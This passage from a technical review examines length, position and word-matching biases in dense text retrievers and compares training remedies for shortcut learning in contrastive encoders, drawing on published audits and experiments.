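In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built controlled pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked facts. Each fact links a subject to an answer, such as a video game to its publisher, and a template turns it into a question. For each type of bias, they used 250 questions and compared the scores of two documents that both contain the answer.

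| Bias | Document with the advantage | Comparison document |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The answer sentence and the rest of the article |
| Literal match | The subject's name as in the question | Another form of the name |
| Position | The answer sentence first | The answer sentence last |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two sentences naming the subject | The answer sentence and two that don't |

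The audit covered Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, and five retrievers trained on MS MARCO: a further-trained Contriever, RetroMAE, COCO-DR and two versions of Dragon. The $t$ statistic is the average difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, an absolute value above 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. Dividing $t$ by $\sqrt{250}$, or 15.8, gives the average difference in standard deviations, which is a better guide to the size of the effect.

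When the question contained a short name, $t$ for literal matches was 14.4 for the further-trained Contriever and 16.6 for Dragon+, or about 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations. When it contained a long name, $t$ was 21 for both models, or 1.3 standard deviations. Fayyaz and colleagues rank brevity, position and literal matching as the most serious biases, and repetition as somewhat weaker.

The literal-match result agrees with the theory that shared rare words contribute a lot to a contrastive score. But some of the drop is reasonable, because if someone asks when "Seyhun" was born, a document about "Houshang Seyhoun" might be about a different person.

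The brevity test compares a single answer sentence with a longer document that also contains sentences unrelated to the question, so it changes content as well as length. Fayyaz and colleagues think the unrelated sentences dilute the answer when the model compresses the document into one vector. But the questions are short, so an encoder that matched lengths would also score the single sentence higher, and the test can't separate dilution from a length feature. Repeating the answer sentence would add length without diluting the answer.

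The most striking result comes from combining the biases in a pair of documents. One document names the subject twice and then adds a sentence about it that lacks the answer. The other has the answer sentence in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. When the question is who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeats the title and mentions mixed reviews, while the second places the publisher's name among sentences about a Nigerian town.

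| Model | Answer-bearing document scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4 |
| RetroMAE | 0.4 |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.8 |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8 |
| Dragon+ | 1.2 |
| COCO-DR | 2.4 |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0 |

Even the best model ranked the answer-bearing document first in only 20 of 250 cases. However, eight of that document's nine sentences were about something else, so a model that judged overall topic perfectly would also have chosen the other document. The experiment shows how badly a retriever can fail when someone designs documents to exploit it, which matters for security, but it is weak evidence of how retrievers perform in ordinary searches.

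In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues found that using a language model to rewrite the query reduced these four biases by 54% overall across six retrievers, but not when several biases acted together.

### Where the answer is in the document

The cause of position bias has been studied the most thoroughly. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measures the bias without rearranging any documents. A language model wrote questions about the beginning, middle or end of 13,902 web passages, each 500 to 1,024 words long. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for some of the systems.

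| System | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| bge-m3, one vector per text | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

BM25 matches words regardless of position, so its steady scores suggest that questions about the endings weren't much harder. ColBERTv2 lost 24 points even though it keeps a vector for every token. The reranker, which processes the question and passage together, lost almost nothing, though the researchers tested it and ColBERTv2 on a smaller sample. NV-Embed-v2 is an embedding model without the bias, and the paper suggests that its unusual pooling layer may be responsible.

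Other researchers have looked for the cause of position bias in the architecture. According to Yu, Han and Park's *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (2026), a study of long documents by Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) linked the bias to the token that supplies the embedding, which directs most of its attention to the start of the text. This describes how an encoder favours beginnings, but leaves open whether it learned to do so from training data such as MS MARCO, where the relevant material is mostly near the start of the document.

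Yu and colleagues therefore controlled where the answers were in the training data. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and had a language model write a question for each third. They kept a question only if three rerankers all scored the intended third clearly above the other two. Of 2.9 million questions, 481,236 remained. In a separate check, a language model found that 90.4% of the retained questions it examined were answered only in the intended third.

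They drew four training sets of about 40,900 questions from these. The answers were all at the beginning in one set, all in the middle in another, all at the end in a third, and evenly spread in the fourth. Each set had the same mix of document lengths. They then trained eight pretrained models on each set with InfoNCE, taking all the negatives in a batch from the same length band as the positive. The models had different designs, including one without any explicit encoding of position.

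In all eight models, retrieval was best near the position that the training set emphasised. On questions whose answer began in the first 100 characters of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on endings. When the answer began after the 500th character, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Yu and colleagues measured unevenness as one minus the ratio of the worst position's score to the best's. For this model, balanced training reduced unevenness to 0.068, from 0.409 after training on endings. The reduction across the eight models was between 57% and 87%, but this was always relative to the worst of the three skewed training sets, which is probably more extreme than most real training data.

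Two further tests strengthen this result. The researchers moved the evidence passage within a document while keeping the question and the other text fixed. For ModernBERT-base, position explained 83% to 92% of the variation between average scores after skewed training, and 0.1% after balanced training. When they removed the position vectors from BERT, skewed training produced almost no trend from beginning to end, and retrieval still worked. The bias arises only if the architecture supplies position information, but the training data largely determine its direction.

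Standard benchmarks can hide position bias. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence is mostly near the beginning of documents, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while models with balanced training averaged 0.357. A developer choosing by this score would pick the more biased models.

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as shortcut learning, but this shortcut differs from word count because every candidate document has a beginning, so position alone can't identify the positive. An encoder trained on beginnings still has to match the content there, but it can ignore the other two-thirds of the document with little increase in the loss. This is closer to feature suppression, since the encoder may fail to represent useful material later in the document.

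### The same models before and after contrastive training

Most of these audits cover only finished models, but Yu and colleagues also examined their eight models before retrieval training. They split each document into tenths, embedded each tenth separately, and compared it with the embedding of the whole document. In ModernBERT-base, the similarity scores of the most and least similar tenths differed by only 0.032 before retrieval training, and by 0.259 after training on the beginnings of documents.

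Before training, Qwen3-0.6B more clearly favored one part of the document, the end, probably because it takes its embedding from the final token. Removing the last third of a document changed the embedding by 0.102, while removing either of the other thirds changed it by no more than 0.014. After training on beginnings, removing the first third had by far the largest effect, at 0.257. Some models kept part of their original tendency. In another test, GPT-2-medium's similarity was highest for evidence at the very end of the document after all three kinds of skewed training, even though its overall rankings followed the training data.

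The length attack was also tested on MiniLM before and after contrastive training on duplicate questions. Before training, repeating text lowered the similarities between texts and made the tokens within each text less similar. Repetition had the opposite effects after training, so the training changed how the encoder responded to length. This need not mean that the encoder had learned to match lengths, because two people asking the same question seldom use exactly the same number of words, and length should therefore have been a much weaker clue than in SimCSE.

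Xiao and colleagues also shuffled the words of one sentence in each STS-B pair. They measured how much this changed the distribution of similarity scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. With contrastive training, the divergence fell from 0.766 to 0.258 for MiniLM and from 0.819 to 0.302 for MPNet. The trained encoders apparently depended less on word order and behaved more like bag-of-words models, although comparing whole distributions can miss changes in individual pairs' scores that cancel out.

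Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact Or Facsimile?*, compared 12 embedding models with the language models they were built from. The embedding models were 12 to 43 percentage points less accurate on a test of factual knowledge. They had evidently lost some of that knowledge or become less able to use it, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether surface statistics replaced it.

The original Contriever is the retriever closest to instance discrimination. It learned to match segments of the same document, with other texts as negatives. Fayyaz and colleagues tested it on pairs of documents made from a single article, one with the answer to a query and one with only the subject's name. On average, it scored the document without the answer higher. Its training did little to discourage this, because both documents would count as matches for other text from that article. Further training on MS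 MARCO raised its nDCG@10 on a collection of real questions from 0.25 to 0.50, but the resulting model had one of the strongest position biases in the study.

Both versions of Contriever had contrastive training, so comparing them can't show what the first stage changed in the pretrained model. Coelho and colleagues (2024) did track position bias across training stages. According to both *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* and Yu and colleagues, they found that it emerged during contrastive training on unlabelled text and grew stronger with training on MS MARCO. Fayyaz and colleagues have no measurements of the brevity and literal-matching biases from before the contrastive stage, so those biases could predate it.

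## Trials of general remedies

Word repetition, length-matched batches and training on repeated text all target length, while setwise contrast targets words specific to one document, so a developer must already suspect a particular shortcut to choose one of them. More general remedies change where the pairs come from, what else is in the batch, how hard the task is, or the loss itself. The remedies that require the least knowledge of the shortcut also have the least evidence from text, because researchers have tried most of them only on images.

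### Taking pairs from different parts of a document

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, used pairs that share much less than two altered copies of a text, which are almost identical. In their inverse cloze task, the encoder receives a sentence and has to find the passage it came from among the 4,096 passages in the batch. They deleted the sentence from its passage in 90% of the examples so that the encoder couldn't just look for the same string of words. One of their sentences describes animals that are slower than horses but have great stamina, without naming them, so the encoder has to work out that it belongs with a passage on zebras.

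They left the sentence in place in the other 10% because matching words is useful in search. To check this choice, they varied the deletion rate and measured how many questions the complete question-answering system got exactly right on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The standard system scored 31.3% on the development questions. Never deleting the sentence lowered the score by 6 points, to about the level of a system that used BM25 for retrieval (24.8%), as we would expect if the encoder had learned little beyond word matching. Always deleting the sentence removed the shortcut completely but lowered the score even more, by almost 10 points, because the shortcut was also a useful feature.

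The best rate probably depends on the questions. On SQuAD, whose question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, BM25 beat the learned retriever 33.2% to 20.2% on the test set.

A sentence and its passage have very different lengths, so the encoder can't match them by looking for equal lengths. Lee and colleagues cut Wikipedia into passages of at most 288 word pieces that end at sentence boundaries, so passage lengths vary. If every passage had exactly 288 pieces, deleting a 20-piece sentence would leave 268, and the encoder could work out the sentence's length from what remained. The variation makes this clue much weaker. Rare words are a bigger concern, since a surname in the sentence often recurs in the rest of the passage.

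*Efficient Retrieval Optimized Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes a variant in which the query is a phrase of one to four words, and phrases whose words have high tf-idf are chosen more often. This is meant to make the model focus on content words, but it also favours incidental rare words such as "marzipan".

Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, trained the retriever Contriever on pairs of spans cropped independently from one document, with 10% of the tokens deleted from each. Whether a developer fixes the length of the spans or draws each length at random, one span's length barely helps predict the other's, so cropping removes the length clue more thoroughly than repeating a few sub-words does.

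Cropping does less to prevent matching on rare words. The two spans can overlap, and about 81% of the tokens in the overlap survive deletion in both. Izacard and colleagues note that overlap encourages exact matching, similar to BM25. Even when the spans don't overlap, a name used throughout a document would usually appear in both. This is consistent with the audit by Fayyaz and colleagues, in which Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO, strongly preferred documents that spelled a name the same way as the question.

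In an ablation on English Wikipedia, cropping gave better retrieval than the inverse cloze task. Izacard and colleagues suggest that stability is part of the reason, since cropping draws both spans from the same distribution, which suits their queue of negatives, so the result is weak evidence about shortcuts. Removing length as a clue also does not teach a model to handle long texts. On Touché-2020, a collection of long documents, Contriever with further training scored 23.0 and BM25 scored 36.7 (nDCG@10, multiplied by 100).

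Both methods need only unlabelled documents and add almost no computation.

### Filling a batch from one source

Large training collections mix sources such as encyclopedia articles, forum posts and scientific abstracts, which differ in length, layout and stock phrases. If a batch of 64 candidates mixes eight equally common sources, an encoder that recognises only the source has an expected loss of at most ln(1 + 63/8), or 2.18 nats, compared with 4.16 for guessing. When the whole batch comes from one source, recognising the source does not lower the loss.

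Drawing each batch from a single source requires a developer to know where each text came from but, unlike matching negatives by length, not which feature would serve as the shortcut. The drawback is that, by Proposition 2 of Robinson and colleagues, training does not reward an encoder for representing anything that all the candidates share. If one source is a medical database and another a recipe site, single-source batches never reward the encoder for telling medicine from cooking, though they do reward finer distinctions within medicine. Length and rare words also vary within a source, so the encoder can still use them as shortcuts.

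Contriever drew each batch from a single source, half of them from Wikipedia and half from CCNet, a collection of web pages. But it isn't a clean example, because its negatives came from a queue of earlier batches. Unless each source had its own queue, about half of the negatives would have come from the other source, and recognising the source would still have reduced the loss by up to 0.69 nats. The ablations by Izacard and colleagues cover the type and number of negatives, the augmentation and the corpus, so they don't show what unmixed batches contribute.

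A researcher could run that comparison with public materials. Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024) released the training code and full curated data for a text embedding model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, described in *Nomic Embed*. The researcher could train the model once with mixed batches and once with unmixed ones, then measure how well a linear classifier identifies the source and the subject from each version's embeddings. The results would show whether the encoder had lost information about one and gained information about the other.

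The most closely related evidence is discouraging. Grouping texts of similar length into batches barely changed SimCSE's scores, and grouping similar scenes didn't help Tonmoy's audio model, although both groupings may have been too coarse.

Izacard and colleagues also varied the number of negatives in the queue from 2,048 to 131,072. Retrieval improved on average as the number rose, though not equally on every collection. This is consistent with the theory that an encoder gains more from learning a second feature when there are more negatives, but more negatives could help for other reasons.

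### Lower temperatures and harder negatives

A developer can also make the task harder or easier without changing the data. Robinson and colleagues tested this on Trifeature, whose images vary independently in colour, shape and texture. They varied the temperature and how strongly the sampling favours negatives similar to the anchor. With a high temperature or easy negatives, a linear classifier could read colour well from the embeddings, but shape and texture poorly. Lowering the temperature or using harder negatives improved its results on shape and texture but worsened them on colour.

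Colour is easy to learn, and a linear classifier can predict it well from the features of an untrained network. Once an encoder represents colour, the negatives most similar to an anchor share its colour. Giving these negatives more weight rewards the encoder for learning shape and texture, but it also removes much of the reward for keeping colour.

Making the contrastive task harder would likewise make a document encoder rely less on whichever feature it currently uses. An encoder that relied on length would shift towards subject matter, but one that already represented subject matter would shift towards names and style.

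It is also hard to know how far to lower the temperature. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR on Trifeature at three temperatures. Readout accuracy for shape was 66% at 0.1, 81% at 0.25 and 44% at 0.5, so the lowest temperature wasn't the best. They also used CIFAR-MNIST, in which each photograph has a handwritten digit in a fourth channel. The digit is a strong shortcut, and a low temperature helped only slightly. Readout accuracy for the photograph's class was 29% at 0.1 and 10%, the level of guessing, at both higher temperatures.

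Changing the temperature adds no computation to a training run, but choosing a good value requires several runs and a labelled test of the feature the encoder might be losing.

### A margin on the scores

Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to improve some features without losing others. During training, the method makes the small change to the candidates' embeddings that raises the loss the most, to weaken whatever the encoder is using to find the positive.

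Let $v$ be the anchor's embedding, with unit length, and let $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ be its dot products with the positive and the negatives. The loss depends on each candidate only through its dot product with $v$. The most damaging change of length $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the positive's embedding by $-\varepsilon v$ and each negative's by $+\varepsilon v$. This lowers $s^+$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises every $s_i^-$ by $\varepsilon$, so no search is necessary. The altered loss is

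$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\ln \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}} = \ln\left(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i^- - s^+)/\tau}\right).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. In the opening example about the striker, the similarities were 0.8 for the positive and 0.6 and 0.1 for the negatives, which gave a loss of 0.13 nats at a temperature of 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the similarities become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.70 nats. Separating the striker sentence from the referee sentence can now reduce the loss by much more.

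The right-hand form shows that the margin has the same effect on the loss as including $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ copies of every negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1.5 copies at a temperature of 0.5, 7.4 at 0.1 and 55 at 0.05. This helps when some negatives resemble the anchor. It can't help much when a shortcut separates the positive widely from every negative, because no copy matches the anchor on the shortcut feature. If the positive scores 1 and 63 negatives score 0 at a temperature of 0.05, the loss is practically zero even with the margin.

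On Trifeature, the method improved the linear readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried, averaged over three runs. On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of ordinary photographs, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. This gain is small but larger than the variation between runs. It doesn't show that a shortcut was responsible, since nobody had identified one in those photographs. The method also raised the share of variation in a measure of lung function explained by chest scans from 0.566 to 0.615, but most of the other medical outcomes changed much less.

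The method takes two lines of code, adds almost no computation and doesn't require identifying the shortcut. It did less well in later trials with stronger shortcuts. On CIFAR-MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that the readout of the photograph fell from 29% without the margin to 11% with it.

### Training in stages

Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to learn neglected features without losing those the encoder already has. They first train an encoder as usual, then group its embeddings into clusters. If the encoder relies on colour, the clusters should correspond to colours. They then train another encoder, taking each anchor's negatives only from its own cluster, so that colour no longer distinguishes the anchor from its negatives. After further rounds, they concatenate the embeddings from all the stages.

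The table gives linear readout, in per cent, for this method and several alternatives. The temperature schedule varies the temperature during training. Feature dropout alters the input images to disrupt the features the encoder is using.

| Method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Photograph | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81 | 99 | 100 | 29 | 98 |
| Margin on the scores | 99 | 99 | 100 | 11 | 99 |
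| Temperature schedule | 93 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 99 |
| Feature dropout | 75 | 73 | 78 | 78 | 86 |
| Training in stages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 99 |

The shape, texture and colour columns are from Trifeature, and the other two are from CIFAR-MNIST. Feature dropout also recovered most of the photograph's class, but it damaged texture, colour and the digit. Only staged training recovered the photograph's class without harming any other feature.

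Staged training also ran for three stages of 200 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 200 epochs in total for SimCLR, and produced an embedding three times as long. The temperature schedule ran for 600 epochs and still failed on the photographs, so longer training probably doesn't explain the difference. Joining three ordinary SimCLR encoders would have been a useful further control.

The number of clusters also matters. With only two clusters per stage on CIFAR-MNIST, the photograph's class stayed suppressed through stage 4 and then appeared abruptly at stage 5, presumably because the combined clusters had by then become fine enough that the digit was no longer much use.

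Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, starting from the published model and training three more stages on 12 million captioned images. They tested it on MMVP, which checks whether a model can match similar-looking images to statements such as "a rabbit facing left". Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6% for the larger of two versions. The scores are consistent with a test of only 15 items for each of nine attributes, so the improvement would be from 27 correct answers to 44. The extra captioned images could account for some of the gain. On orientation and direction, the score fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Because the stages shared their early layers, the four-stage image encoder had only 75% more parameters than the original.

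Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, but the method depends on clustering, which suits some surface statistics better than others. Documents could easily form clusters by length. Rare words are more difficult, because each cluster has to be large enough to fill a batch. With $K$ clusters in each of $N$ rounds, $M$ training examples and batches of size $b$, the requirement is

$$K^N \le \frac{M}{b}.$$

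A million documents split into batches of 1,000 allow at most 1,000 combined clusters. A word found in one document in 10,000 would occur in only 100 of the million documents, too few to fill a batch. The later stages could therefore still rely on rare words.

Staged training adds the missing feature but keeps the shortcut. This is fine for a classifier, which can ignore the coordinates it doesn't need, but a search engine compares whole embeddings. Suppose the first encoder represents only document length and the next only subject, and both produce embeddings with norm 1. The cosine of the concatenated embeddings is then the average of the two separate cosines. A document with the right length but an unrelated subject could score (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as a document on the right subject with an unrelated length. To rank the second document higher, a developer would have to find out what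 each stage represents and weight them differently.

### Reconstructing the text

If an encoder discards the subject of a text, the text can't be reconstructed from its embedding. Bleeker and colleagues applied this idea to their captioned photographs with planted numbers. Reconstructing a caption word by word takes a lot of computation, so they trained a small additional network to predict a single vector from the caption's embedding. That vector was the same caption's embedding from Sentence-BERT, an existing sentence encoder. They either added the prediction error to the contrastive loss or required it to stay below a set limit.

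They tested the margin method on the same data. The table gives retrieval scores out of 600 on pairs without numbers. The score before each arrow is from ordinary contrastive training on numbered pairs, and the score after it is from the same training with the remedy. The baselines for the two remedies come from separate runs.

| Model and data | Margin | Reconstruction | Trained without numbers |
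|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436.7 → 495.2 | 436.2 → 463.6 | 543.5 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 159.4 → 235.5 | 149.4 → 223.4 | 447.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 2.9 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 274.6 | 409.0 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 71.3 | 363.8 |

For VSE++, which was trained from scratch, reconstruction recovered about two-thirds of the loss on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO. The margin had no effect, as expected from the copying argument when no other pair in the batch shares the number. For CLIP, the margin recovered about half of the loss on Flickr30k. CLIP already represented the content of the pictures, and the margin may have made it discard that content more slowly, which is easier than creating an incentive to learn it.

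Without planted numbers, reconstruction also raised VSE++'s score on Flickr30k slightly, from 409.0 to 419.6, but made no clear difference to CLIP. The margin lowered VSE++'s score from 409.3 to 400.7.

This is a trial on text because part of the model encodes captions, but the captions are only single sentences paired with images. The remedy doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is, but it does need a trustworthy target encoder. An encoder trained by reconstructing the target's embeddings will copy any bias in them, such as too much weight on rare words or sensitivity to length. Neural topic models avoid this problem by reconstructing word counts instead.

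Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which adding an autoencoder preserved some features but weakened others. Zhang and colleagues consider reconstruction too computationally demanding for models on the scale of CLIP. Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with reconstruction, but on far smaller collections than CLIP's original training data. The Sentence-BERT vectors account for a modest part of the computation, since a developer could compute them once and store them.

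### The zero-flow criterion

Wang and colleagues replaced InfoNCE with a loss that should reach its minimum only when the embedding contains all the information that one view gives about the other. They adapted their zero-flow encoder from rectified flow, an image-generation method that learns to move points from one distribution to another.

Draw $X$ and $X'$ independently from two distributions, and look at all the pairs with the same midpoint $z$. The average direction of travel at that midpoint is

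$$v_{1/2}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[X'-X \;\middle|\; \tfrac12(X+X')=z\right].$$

If the distributions are identical, every pair is as likely as the same pair in reverse order, so the differences average to zero. Wang and colleagues also proved that if the average is zero at every midpoint, the distributions are identical. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while $X'$ is 1 with probability 0.8. The midpoint is 0.5 after a step up from 0 to 1, which has probability 0.4, or a step down from 1 to 0, which has probability 0.1. The average step at that midpoint is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6, which is not zero, so the distributions differ.

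One method trains an encoder $f$ on two views of one input, $X$ and $Y$, and two views of another, $X'$ and $Y'$, comparing cases where $f(Y')=f(Y)$. If the embedding contains everything that $Y$ reveals about $X$, then $X$ and $X'$ have the same distribution in these cases and the average training step is zero. An encoder that recorded only word count would fail this test. If $Y$ were a football report, $X$ would be about football, but $X'$ could be about anything of the same length. Training would therefore still push the encoder to represent the subject after it had learned word count.

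They tested this on the watermarked images described earlier, using the same encoder architecture as for SimCLR. The table gives linear readout in per cent.

| Dataset | Zero-flow, clean | Zero-flow, watermarked | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 49.8 | 52.2 | 70.2 | 10.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 16.1 | 16.6 | 31.1 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | 6.2 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |

The watermarks did not harm the zero-flow encoder, but it was far less accurate than SimCLR on clean images. The masked autoencoder did better than zero-flow on all three watermarked sets. Wang and colleagues weren't trying to beat SimCLR on clean images, but a developer who doesn't know whether the data contain a strong shortcut would have to weigh the certain loss of accuracy from using zero-flow against the possible loss from a shortcut.

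Images reconstructed from the zero-flow embeddings showed both the picture and the watermark. This is expected because the two views share the watermark. The method adds the missing features without removing the shortcut. The embedding must also be small, since otherwise the encoder could pass the test by copying its input, but a small embedding may not hold everything the views share.

The method needs a second network to estimate the average step, and its training loss enforces the criterion only at sampled points. It also doesn't apply directly to text, because words such as "goal" and "bond" have no midpoint between them. Wang and colleagues suggest first converting discrete data to continuous vectors. For documents, those vectors would probably come from another encoder, which might already have lost information about the document's subject.

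### Fisher contrastive learning

Wu and colleagues, whose definition of suppression by linear readout appeared earlier, take their loss from Fisher's discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. Each document in a batch counts as a group with two members, its two views. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the embeddings vary within these groups, and $\Sigma_B$ how much the group averages differ from one another. The loss is

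$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \mathrm{tr}\left((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Training favours embeddings that change little between views but a lot between documents.

The score is a sum over directions in the embedding space, so an encoder can always raise it by filling an unused direction with a new feature. For a coordinate with a variance of 1 that is uncorrelated with the others, the contribution in a large batch is

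$$\frac{1+\mu}{1+2\lambda-\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the correlation of the feature between the two views. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature that the views share exactly contributes 10, one with a correlation of 0.9 contributes 6.3, and one with a correlation of 0.5 contributes 2.1. Wu and colleagues proved that, under conditions that include a clear gap in $\mu$ between the features the embedding has room for and the rest, the best encoder allows perfect linear readout of the most stable features.

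This guarantee is weaker comfort for documents, because surface statistics are often the most stable features, as word count is under synonym replacement. One statistic can also fill many coordinates. If there are 32 possible word counts, there are 31 uncorrelated functions of word count, and the two views share each of them exactly. An encoder with 31 coordinates could therefore reach the highest possible score without representing the document's subject. The same problem can arise in real embeddings with hundreds of coordinates, because real documents have hundreds of different lengths.

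The published simulation used inputs with two informative coordinates and 16 irrelevant ones, and augmentation added the same amount of noise to each. In a single reported run with two classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 85.3% accurate on the Fisher embeddings and 58.0% accurate on SimCLR's. But the informative coordinates varied much more than the irrelevant ones, so the noise disturbed them proportionally less. This made them the stable features, which the method is designed to favour. The simulation therefore doesn't test the harder case, where the irrelevant coordinates are more stable than the informative ones.

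Wu and colleagues also trained encoders on images of white blood cells and then fine-tuned them to recognise a type of leukaemia. The Fisher encoder diagnosed 18 of 24 patients correctly (75.0%) and the SimCLR encoder 16 (66.7%), a difference of only two patients. Wu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and have not tried the method on text.

For a batch of $N$ inputs and embeddings with $d$ coordinates, the Fisher loss takes on the order of $Nd^2+d^3$ operations, while the usual contrastive loss takes $N^2d$. The Fisher loss therefore takes fewer operations when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

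### Comparing the remedies

For each remedy, the table shows what a developer would need to know to use it, whether anyone has tried it on text, and how it affects the shortcut.

| Remedy | Knowledge needed in advance | Trials on text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse cloze | That copied wording is a clue | Yes | Removes most copied sentences, but not recurring words |
| Independent cropping | Which clues cropping disturbs | Yes | Removes most of the length clue, but still rewards shared words |
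| Single-source batches | The source of each text | In use, but without a comparison that isolates them | Remove the reward for recognising the source |
| Low temperature, hard negatives | Which feature to protect | Shortcut trials on images only | Exchange one feature for another |
| Margin on the scores | None | Captions | Strengthens other features if the shortcut is not too strong |
| Training in stages | None | Image encoders only | Adds features and keeps the shortcut |
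| Reconstruction | A trustworthy target | Captions | Adds features, with partial recovery |
| Zero-flow | None | No | Adds features and keeps the shortcut |
| Fisher loss | None | No | Favours stable features, which may include the shortcut |
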